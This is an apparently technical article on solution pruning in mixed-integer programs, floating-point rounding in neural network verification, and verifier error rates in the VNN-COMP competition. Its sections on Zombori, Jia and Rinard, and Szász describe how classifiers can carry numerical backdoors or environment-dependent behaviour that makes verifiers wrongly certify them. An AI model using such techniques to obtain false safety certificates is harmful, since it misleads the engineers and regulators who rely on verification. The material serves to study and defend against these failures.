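In the generator problem, deleting the large generators loses nothing, whereas deleting the small ones raises the cost from 12 to 14.

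Deletions that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose a company needs one warehouse and can choose A or B, which cost 5 each, or C, which costs 8. Deleting either A or B is safe because the other remains, but deleting both raises the cost to 8. Li and Hai therefore apply deletions one at a time and check each against the program left by the earlier ones, unless each deletion preserves every optimal plan.

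### Why a zero gap is not enough

The solver still reports a gap of zero after small generators are deleted, because it computes both of the gap's bounds from the pruned program, without considering the plan that costs 12.

Li and Hai measured the effect of pruning on rail507, a public benchmark in which the goal is to find the cheapest collection of sets that covers 507 requirements. They deleted 99.5% of its 63,009 candidate sets. The solver then took 7.7 seconds to find the pruned program's optimum, 176. The full program took 530 seconds, and its optimum is 174. The loss is small, but someone who saw only the pruned run could not have known that.

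A relaxation of the unpruned program gives the missing lower bound. For the generators, this bound is 10.5, so the true optimum lies between 10.5 and 14, a gap of 3.5.

The relaxation can also show that a particular candidate is safe to delete. The solver forces the candidate into the solution, solves the relaxation, and compares the result with the best plan already known. If the relaxed cost is higher, no optimal plan contains the candidate. For example, suppose the best known plan costs 12. Forcing in two large generators gives a relaxed cost of 14, so the solver can delete all plans with two or more. Forcing in just one gives 10.5, which is below 12, so the solver can't rule out plans with one, even though the optimal plan contains no large generator. The test therefore never removes an optimal plan, but it can fail to identify some safe deletions.

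A candidate that the relaxation leaves unused can still be part of the true optimum, so its absence from the relaxed solution doesn't justify deleting it. For example, the relaxed generator plan uses 1.5 large generators and no small ones, but deleting the small ones would remove the true optimum.

For a neural network verifier, the candidates are possible counterexamples. Suppose a predictor classifies a neuron as off for every allowed image, and the verifier fixes the neuron's binary variable z at 0. This removes every image that activates the neuron from the search, so a result of INFEASIBLE no longer rules out counterexamples among those images. To justify removing them, the verifier can set z to 1 and compute a lower bound on the safety margin in the relaxation. If the bound is positive, the removed images contain no counterexample.

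### Checking a predictor's deletions

CASP, short for Certificate-Augmented Solution Pruning, applies such tests to deletions proposed by a machine-learning model. It makes a deletion only if the deletion passes a polynomial-time check. If the pruned problem is infeasible or too slow to solve, CASP uses an ordinary approximation algorithm instead. A bad prediction can waste time, but the result stays within the guaranteed limit.

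What the check guarantees depends on the problem. For the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the check is the forcing test described above, and it always preserves the optimum. For set covering, the usual check guarantees only that the cost rises by at most a factor of f, where f is the largest number of sets that cover any one requirement. On rail507, f is 7,753, so the guarantee for the deletions that passed the check is worthless in practice. Another test looks stricter because it confirms that the relaxation leaves a set unused, but preserving the optimum then depends on an assumption that the program can't generally check.

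Li and Hai trained a classifier to predict which candidates appear in no optimal solution, then used its predictions with and without the checks.

| Test problems | Unchecked deletions | Checked deletions |
|---|---|---|
| knapsack, same types as in training | optimum lost in 83% of cases, by less than 0.15% | no loss |
| knapsack, new types | optimum lost in 97.9% of cases, by up to 26.2% | no loss |
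| set covering, new types | up to 10 of 30 problems became infeasible | none infeasible, cost at most 0.071% higher |

The checks allowed nearly all the pruning in set covering. On the two new knapsack types, they accepted 3.8% of the deletions for one and none for the other, so the solver had to work on almost the full problem. The predictor was least reliable on these problems, and a developer who had tested it only on familiar ones would have seen losses too small to worry about.

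### Predicting the whole reduced program

*Fast and Interpretable Mixed-Integer Linear Program Solving by Learning Model Reduction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets a model predict almost everything. Its method is for companies that solve many programs that differ only slightly in their numbers. For each new program, a neural network predicts the values of the whole-number variables and which constraints hold with equality at the optimum. The method fixes those variables, keeps only those constraints and solves the remaining linear program.

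If the prediction is right, the small program has the same optimum as the original. If it is wrong, the small program's optimal cost can be too high, because fixing variables rules out some valid solutions, or too low, because dropping constraints allows invalid ones. In the generator problem, the solver would report an optimal solution after either of two wrong predictions. Predicting two large generators gives a valid plan that costs too much, and predicting one small generator, with the power requirement dropped, gives a plan that costs 6 but supplies too little power.

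Li and colleagues count a result as accurate if its relative constraint violation and its relative distance from the optimal cost are both at most 0.0001. On the smallest version of a fuel-cell control problem, 97.66% of results were accurate, compared with 86.68% for the best earlier method of this kind. On inventory problems with about 100,000 constraints on average, around 90% were accurate. They report speedups of two to four orders of magnitude over Gurobi, though on the smallest fuel-cell problem the longest solving time fell only from 0.379 to 0.061 seconds.

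These are averages over test problems similar to the training data, and they don't show which results are inaccurate. Violated constraints are easy to detect by checking the solution against the original program, and the method uses this check to choose among its best few predictions. Excess cost is harder to detect, because the optimal cost is unknown when the method is in use. A lower bound from the unpruned relaxation would show how large the excess could be, but computing it requires solving a larger linear program.

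## Rounding and tolerances between the proof and the running system

Even if an engineer encodes a whole network exactly and prunes nothing, the solver and the deployed network both calculate with rounded numbers. The solver also accepts answers that slightly violate its constraints. These effects are usually far too small to matter, but a safety proof has to hold for every input, and researchers have found inputs for which rounding makes the proven claim false.

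### What a solver accepts as zero

Solvers allow small constraint violations because they would otherwise reject good solutions over rounding in the last digit. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, in the version 13 manual, gives a default feasibility tolerance of 0.000001, so the solver treats a ≤ b as satisfied if a exceeds b by no more than that. The default integrality tolerance is 0.00001, so a binary variable with the value 0.00001 counts as 0. Engineers can tighten both tolerances to 0.000000001 but can't set them to zero, according to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* and *FeasibilityTol*.

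A big-M constant magnifies the integrality tolerance. Suppose a model contains the constraint y ≤ M·z with M = 1,000,000, which is meant to force y to zero when z = 0. The solver accepts z = 0.00001 as zero, so y can reach 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10.

The same leak affects the ReLU encoding. If an engineer sets the bounds l and u to −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, a neuron with input x = −5 can output 10 in the model, although the real neuron outputs 0. With u = 3, the leak is at most 0.00003, so tight bounds also make the model more accurate.

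Ordinary users run into this leak. In a thread on Gurobi's user forum, *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), someone with a model of about 400,000 variables asked how to avoid numerical problems. Renan Garcia replied that the binary variable could be as large as 0.00001 and still count as zero, which allowed the other variable to reach 0.045. The best remedy is a smaller M. If none is available, the engineer can use an indicator constraint, which expresses "if z = 0, then y = 0" without an M but often takes longer to solve. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes a setting, off by default, that makes the solver try harder to avoid such leaks.

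Tolerances let a solver accept extra solutions if it comes across them, but the solver doesn't search for them. Tolerances therefore don't work like a true relaxation, which would preserve "safe" verdicts, and the same model can come out as feasible or infeasible depending on the algorithm. For example, no number satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.0000000001, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance. An engineer can test a suspicious counterexample by running the network on it, but a suspicious INFEASIBLE result provides no input to test.

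The tolerances are also absolute, so their effect depends on the units. Changing a variable's units gives an equivalent problem in exact arithmetic, but it can change the solver's answer. Gurobi demonstrates this by randomly rescaling the 2,172 variables of a linear program. With factors of up to 1,000, the solver found the same optimum as before. With factors of up to 10 million, it still reported that optimum but warned that the solution violated the original constraints by as much as 839,220. With factors of up to 100 million, it stopped almost immediately and reported "Infeasible or unbounded model".

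### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits: 53 in double precision and 24 in single precision, the usual format for neural networks. Just above 2^53, about nine quadrillion, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 then gives 0 instead of 1. If the computer subtracts 2^53 before adding 1, it gets the correct answer. In single precision, the same thing happens at 2^24, or 16,777,216.

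| Calculation, from left to right | Single precision | Double precision | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this sum into parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library, so the same network can give different outputs on two machines. In ordinary networks the differences are tiny, because the numbers in a sum rarely differ in size as much as those in the table.

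Even tiny rounding differences can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls when x rises. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. For the larger x, the denominator is rounded up enough to lower the result by more than the larger numerator raises it.

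### Errors inside the solver

MILP verifiers pass their programs to solvers that calculate in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network's designer can exploit this. They built small networks whose behaviour changes completely depending on whether a particular rounding error occurs, and checked them using MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK as solvers. All 8,500 variants had a counterexample by design, but all three solvers reported every variant as infeasible, meaning that no counterexample existed.

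They also hid such a network inside the digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had found adversarial examples on 4.38% of test images. This created a backdoor that let a small change to any image, well within the permitted 0.1 per pixel, shift the predicted label. Every test image therefore had an adversarial example, so the correct result was 100%, but MIPVerify again reported 4.38%. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was still 98.11%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor either.

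Using the same number format in the solver and the network doesn't prevent rounding differences between them. A commercial solver rearranges sums according to heuristics that are mostly trade secrets, so the engineer can't make it add numbers in the same order as the network.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues added random noise to the weights, on the scale of a billionth of each weight. The noise disabled the backdoor in about half the cases. In a network where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify now found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images. The noise didn't affect the original classifier, whose result remained 4.38%. A certifier could therefore add the noise and approve only the altered network for use. This defence works against the attack Zombori and colleagues tested, but they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

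### Different arithmetic in the verifier and the network

The second study, Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), left the networks' weights alone. Jia and Rinard trained a digit classifier and a photograph classifier in the normal way for robust networks. They checked both with MIPVerify, using the Gurobi solver, which works in double precision. The networks ran in single precision in the machine-learning library PyTorch, with five methods of computing convolutions.

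For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched among the allowed changes for one that altered the running network's label. They repeated the search for every convolution method and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

| Convolution method | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
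| matrix multiplication on a CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default on a CPU | 3 | 12 |
| matrix multiplication on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| implicit matrix multiplication on a GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd algorithm on a GPU | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and its results contradicted the verifier most often. A proof that passes this test with one algorithm may fail with another, so switching to a faster library can invalidate the verifier's result even if the weights don't change.

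The dimmed images were chosen to lie almost exactly on the boundary between robust and not robust, so these figures don't measure how often proofs fail in practice. The unsuccessful cases don't show that the other proofs were valid either, because in some of them the verifier ran out of time before finding a promising starting point for the search.

CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses a relaxation, was harder to fool. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. The slack in its bounds acted as an unintended safety margin. Jia and Rinard could fool CROWN too when they also chose the network's structure and weights.

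### When the proof covers only the real-valued network

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness, because a verifier can be free of numerical errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, despite rounding in the verifier's floating-point calculations. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, including when the order of operations varies from run to run.

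Verifiers usually achieve theoretical soundness through interval analysis with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that neither this method nor its variants guarantee practical soundness. For example, a verifier might compute the sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 by adding the two large numbers first, which gives the interval [0, 0], and then adding 1, which gives [1, 1]. This interval contains the exact answer, so the bound is theoretically sound. But a network that adds 2^24 and 1 first, in single precision, outputs 0, which lies outside the interval.

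If the verifier uses the network's order of operations and precision, the interval it computes with outward rounding covers the network's output. The network's own rounding always lands between the rounded-down and rounded-up values, so its output stays within the interval. In single precision, for example, outward rounding turns 2^24 + 1 into the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2].

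The verifier may not know the order of the additions. There are more than 34 million ways to group a sum of ten numbers, so trying them all is impractical for a neuron with hundreds of inputs. A general error formula covers every order by allowing an error of roughly n × 2^(−24) times the sum of the absolute values of the n products. For the three numbers above, this error is about 6, so the interval becomes [−5, 7], which is too wide to show even that the sum is positive.

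Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to behave normally in one environment and switch their labels in another, depending on features such as numerical precision or the order of additions. Every verifier they tested could be made to give a wrong answer this way, and they know of no leading tool that is practically sound. Theoretically sound bound propagation avoids the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited, but it doesn't protect against these networks, because it proves a correct result about the real-valued network and the deployed network can behave differently.

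### Failures without an attacker

An engineer might object that all of this requires either a malicious designer or an input with an extremely thin margin. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best evidence for that objection. Its certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin between two scores can change as the input changes. If the margin is larger than this constant times the largest permitted change, no permitted change can alter the label. The certifier calculates in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, but it treats the network as a real-valued function.

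Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained, single-precision classifiers, one each for digits, clothing and photographs. Murray found none at the usual sizes of permitted change, and found them only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to be of interest. Murray then altered the networks' parameters to amplify rounding errors about a million times, which barely changed the networks' accuracy or the certifier's results.

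| Classifier | False certificates, normal training | False certificates, altered parameters |
|---|---|---|
| digits | none found | 24 (0.25%) |
| clothing | none found | 204 (2.5%) |
| photographs | none found | 370 (7.9%) |

These numbers are lower bounds because the search can miss some cases. The certifier did not distinguish the normal networks from the altered ones, since the two are almost the same in exact arithmetic.

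So the reply is reasonable for a developer who trains the network in-house, runs it in single precision and has comfortable margins. It is much weaker for a company or regulator that verifies someone else's network, because the supplier may benefit from a false certificate. It also applies only partly to exact verifiers, which lack the room for rounding errors that a Lipschitz certifier gains by overestimating how quickly the scores can change.

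Thin margins also arise without bad intentions. An engineer who looks for the largest change that a network provably tolerates ends up where the margin is almost zero. A solver minimizing the cost of a design under a safety requirement usually returns one that only just meets it. A property such as "the output never falls when the input rises" has no margin where the output is nearly flat, as with SoftSign.

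Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Murray ran the classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, the search found false certificates for changes of about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than those it found in single precision. Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips often favour 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

### Making the proof cover the deployed network

The simplest remedy is to add a safety margin, either by requiring the right label to win by some amount δ or by verifying a slightly larger range of changes than the one being claimed. This guarantees safety only if δ exceeds the largest possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and then claiming robustness for 0.09999, because nothing shows that the difference is large enough. If a designer scales up the scores, the rounding errors grow too, and a margin that looks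 generous can be small compared with them.

Murray calculates the required margin from the network's weights. Suppose the right label leads by 0.50, the Lipschitz constant is 1.2 and the permitted change is 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the lead can shrink by up to 0.36, which leaves 0.14. If rounding can shift the lead by at most 0.02 for the original image and 0.03 for any altered one, at least 0.09 remains, and the certificate holds for the deployed network. The calculation needs both error bounds because the engineer measures the lead on the rounded network, but the Lipschitz constant applies to the real-valued one. The first bound accounts for rounding in the measured lead, and the second accounts for rounding when the deployed network processes the altered image.

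This method rejected all the false certificates and issued none for the altered networks at the usual sizes of change. On five of six normally trained networks, it reduced the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the photograph network, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Also running that network in double precision and measuring how far the outputs differed raised the share to 33.0%. The method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

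Outward rounding inside the verifier accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, and for the network's if the verifier also models the network's arithmetic. A MILP verifier must apply it when calculating the neuron bounds l and u, because rounding errors can make them invalid. Jia and Rinard consider outward rounding more practical than solving the program in exact fractions, which would prove something only about a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

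However, outward rounding can make the bounds very loose. Murray tested ERAN, a verifier that includes rounding errors in its bounds, on five image networks. When the analysis left out single-precision rounding, 97.1% of the digit images were both correctly classified and verified. Including it reduced this share to 90.5%, and on the other four networks the share fell to 0.02% or less. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding error in each product, and these allowances accumulate from layer to layer.

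Quantised networks avoid the problem by using whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order as long as the result isn't too large to store, so the verifier and the network can compute the same function. Floating-point hardware can also give exact results. If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of 1/16, every product, and so every sum of products, is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the hardware's error is below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact result. The engineer then has to verify the quantised network itself. Jia and Rinard add that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks.

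The remaining option is to specify the number format, order of operations, library and hardware used in deployment. The proof then applies only to that environment, and changing the library or chip requires a new proof. If the order of operations varies between runs, the engineer has to keep it constant or use a bound that covers every order. Common file formats don't record enough of this information. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, a standard format for exchanging networks, omits details that a verifier would need.

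The program code contains many of these details, so an engineer could verify the code instead of the network. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight leading software verifiers on 912 small programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew every correct answer in advance. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. Most couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

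## How often neural network verifiers return a wrong verdict

Networks built to make a verifier return a wrong verdict show that it can fail, but not how often it fails on networks that nobody has tampered with. The best figures on that come from VNN-COMP, the annual competition that runs α,β-CROWN and other verifiers on the same problems. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one verdict that the organisers counted as wrong, and the share of wrong verdicts among those eight ranged from 0.03% to 79%.

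### How the competition scores a verdict

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 images for the same classifier. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A correct "safe" verdict or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. One error therefore cancels 15 correct verdicts, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

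The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require proof from the tool that reports a violation, because they can test a counterexample by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that returned "safe" loses 150 points. If it is invalid or missing, the tool that reported the violation loses 150 points instead. A "safe" verdict is accepted unless another tool provides a valid counterexample.

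The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and they count a negative total as 0. Counting negative totals as 0 weakens the penalty, because further errors on a benchmark don't lower a tool's score if its total there is already negative.

### The 2025 results, counted twice

In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine's hardware but not on another's, as Wu (2025) told entrants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives two sets of results. One requires a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers replay it, and the other allows a tolerance of 0.000001.

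The table covers the regular track, which consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for. The percentages are shares of all definite verdicts, right or wrong.

| Tool | Definite verdicts | Wrong, zero tolerance | Wrong, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,494 | 55 (3.7%) | 437 (29.3%) |
| CORA | 1,874 | 2 (0.1%) | 20 (1.1%) |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 (1.7%) |
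| NeuralSAT | 2,442 | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.7%) |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance raised the total number of errors from 62 to 495, and all 433 additional errors were "safe" verdicts. Each tool lost exactly as many correct "safe" verdicts as it gained errors, while the number of accepted counterexamples didn't change. A counterexample that narrowly failed the exact check therefore earned points with or without the tolerance, but it could refute another tool's "safe" verdict only when the tolerance applied.

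A tolerance of one millionth can matter because counterexamples often lie at the edge of what the property allows. Suppose a pixel may change by at most 0.1. The nearest single-precision number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a counterexample that uses the full change lies just outside the allowed region once the computer has stored it. The network's output can also differ slightly between machines. For example, the wrong label may lead by 0.0000002 on the verifier's graphics processor but trail by 0.0000003 on the organisers' machine. Both counterexamples fail an exact check but pass with the tolerance, and once either is accepted, any "safe" verdict on the same property counts as wrong instead of right.

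Most of the reclassified verdicts came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can answer "safe", a verdict its own description calls "high-confidence but unsound". The safeNLP benchmark contains 1,080 properties of small networks that classify sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. With zero tolerance, SobolBox got credit for 795 "safe" verdicts there. α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the properties and found counterexamples for the other 647, so the two tools earned points for opposite verdicts on at least 362 properties.

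SobolBox was probably wrong about most of these. In 2026, when the organisers required inputs to lie exactly inside the allowed region, three tools still produced accepted counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 properties in that year's version of safeNLP. The higher error count for SobolBox is therefore probably closer to the truth. SobolBox gave far fewer "safe" verdicts in 2026, and on safeNLP it gave none that counted.

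The choice of tolerance also decided which tool won one benchmark. On a set of 200 properties of photograph classifiers, NNV reported 190 as safe and came first with zero tolerance. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts conflicted with them, which matches the number of errors that the tolerance added to NNV's total. Penalizing those 19 verdicts would lower NNV's score on the benchmark from 1,900 points to −1,140. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which could explain such errors. In the overall ranking, only the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped.

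### A stricter check on counterexamples

A tolerance on the constraints prevents rounding from invalidating a genuine counterexample, but it also changes which inputs count as counterexamples. Suppose the property is that an output never reaches 1, and the output's true maximum is 0.9999995. The property is true, but a check with a tolerance of 0.000001 accepts the input that produces this maximum as a counterexample. A verifier that correctly proved the property would then lose 150 points.

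Ladner and colleagues say they changed the rule in 2026 because a problem with no solution may gain one when its constraints are relaxed, and two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. The organisers now check the input without any tolerance and replay it on a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in the ONNX format.

| Input | Output on replay | Points | Refutes "safe" verdicts |
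|---|---|---|---|
| inside the allowed region | violates the property | 10 | yes |
| inside the allowed region | misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| inside the allowed region | misses by more | −150 | no |
| outside the allowed region | any | −150 | no |

Two tools can still earn points for opposite verdicts when a counterexample narrowly fails, but such a counterexample no longer causes a correct proof to be scored as an error. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output may differ from that of the real-valued network that many verifiers analyse.

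### Where the 2026 errors cluster

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Eight tools had errors.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79.0% | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
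| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% | SAT ReLU |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% | image generation |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, among them Vibecheck and PyRAT, gave 11,503 definite verdicts without a known error.

Agate accounts for 84% of the errors. It is an early implementation, and its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers accepted none of them on any benchmark. Agate made 661 errors on safeNLP, where other tools found counterexamples for 662 properties, so it was probably right that these properties were false but couldn't prove it. Some of its other claims were false alarms. On three benchmarks, Agate's penalties outnumber the properties that α,β-CROWN left unproved,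 so at least 14 of the penalties must concern properties that α,β-CROWN had proved.

Excluding Agate, 180 of 24,306 verdicts (0.7%) were wrong. NeuralSAT and nnenum made 140 of these errors on safeNLP, which contains only a third of the instances. With zero tolerance, neither made any errors on that benchmark in 2025. The two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT for both years, so the stricter check on inputs may explain its 86 errors better than a new bug would. If so, NeuralSAT returned flawed counterexamples on safeNLP rather than false proofs of safety.

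The 2026 totals combine false "safe" verdicts with invalid and missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many "safe" verdicts were false. Engineers who rely on these verdicts need a separate count, because a false "safe" verdict can lead them to deploy an unsafe network, whereas an invalid counterexample may waste their time.

### SAT ReLU: formulas with known answers

Two benchmarks test verifiers on problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU from 100 random logical formulas, 50 of them satisfiable, each with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. Manino turned each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

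Such a network needs one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only if p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, so a neuron that computes max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. If each clause has a neuron like this and the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of their outputs, that first output reaches 1 only when every clause holds.

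The verifier may also try values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to reject them. For each variable x, two neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these expressions, and requiring the sum to be at most 0 leaves only true-or-false values.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the right answer for all 100 formulas in this benchmark. CORA got 99 right and one wrong. SuperSimple, a basic tool intended as a baseline, got 65 right and 14 wrong. In 2025, SobolBox made 33 errors on the benchmark, more than half of all its errors at zero tolerance, and found only 10 correct counterexamples. A perfect score is good evidence that a tool handles small ReLU networks correctly, but the benchmark doesn't test other kinds of layer.

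### SoundnessBench: hidden counterexamples

A verifier usually runs a quick attack before it attempts a proof. If the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier stops before the proof step, where it might wrongly declare the property true. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find.

They started with random inputs and labels, and for half of the inputs they chose a nearby point to become the counterexample. This point was near a corner of the allowed region, with every input value changed by at least 98% of the limit. They then trained the network to give the planted point the wrong label while giving the right label to every altered input that an attack discovered, two goals that conflict. They kept the margin of the wrong label small because a large margin makes the point easier for attacks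 to find.

Training only against the latest attack produced no hidden counterexamples, because correcting the network for one altered input often broke it for earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training against the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. They then ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted case in which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks, 206 remained hidden.

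Any "safe" verdict on these 206 cases is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou.

| Verifier | False "safe" verdicts | Network type |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
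| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activations and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When a network used a different step, the library returned invalid bounds without a warning, in effect analyzing a different network. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool uses Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

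Zhou and colleagues also planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark revealed it. One bug made the verifier randomly skip a share of the new subproblems at each step of branch and bound. On the four networks they used, false proofs first appeared when that share reached between 38% and 45%. A verifier that skipped a third of its subproblems would have passed this test, so a clean result doesn't rule out serious bugs.

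The competition uses its own version of SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. The 2025 description stated that every property had a counterexample, so a team could have avoided false proofs by never answering "safe". The 2026 version also includes true properties. Five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and made its only error of the competition, while NeuralSAT found 13 and made 8 errors.

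### Errors that no tool exposes

Outside these two benchmarks, the competition can detect a false "safe" verdict only if some tool finds a counterexample. Tools are least likely to find one on hard problems, where a verifier may be the only one to claim a proof.

In 2023, the verifier Marabou classified every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. According to Zhou and colleagues, these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties that an attack could easily refute, and no competitor found a counterexample to any of the rest.

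The competition used the same benchmark in 2026. Act reported all 200 properties as safe and came first, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample. Act made ten errors on other benchmarks, but the competition results don't show whether any of its 200 verdicts here are wrong.

Agreement between verifiers is also weaker evidence that a verdict is correct when they share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple are all built on the same library, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could have confirmed each other's false proofs on the average-pooling networks.

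The measured rates are therefore lower bounds on the rate of false "safe" verdicts, except where the organisers counted flawed counterexamples as errors. They also depend on the benchmarks, which teams vote on and can tune their tools for. An engineer may bring a new kind of layer that no benchmark has tested, so the 0.03% for α,β-CROWN is not the probability that its next proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require a checkable proof with every "safe" verdict, so that detecting an error no longer depends on another tool finding a counterexample.

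## What the verified property says about real inputs

Even a correct verdict covers only the property the engineer wrote down. The actual requirement is usually vaguer, for example that no harmless change to a picture should alter the classifier's decision. A solver can't use a term as vague as "harmless", so the engineer replaces it with a precisely defined set of inputs. This replacement comes before anyone encodes the network, and it can relax or restrict the problem just as later steps can.

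### Every image within a small distance

The usual replacement lets every value in the image change by up to a fixed amount, called the radius. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 lets each value move up or down by at most two levels, so a proof covers up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

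Most of these images differ from the original by faint random noise. The set leaves out many ordinary changes. Brightening the whole picture by three levels exceeds the radius, although hardly anyone would notice. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel next to an edge white, a change of 255 levels.

The set includes only some of the possible harmless changes. A counterexample inside it shows a real failure, but a proof doesn't cover fog or a shifted camera. If the requirement is only to withstand an attacker who can alter each value by two levels, the set matches it exactly. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) similarly consider such sets useful against malicious attacks but not for changes in the weather, which simple equations often can't describe.

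### Four replacements

Four benchmarks from the verification competition replace the requirement in different ways.

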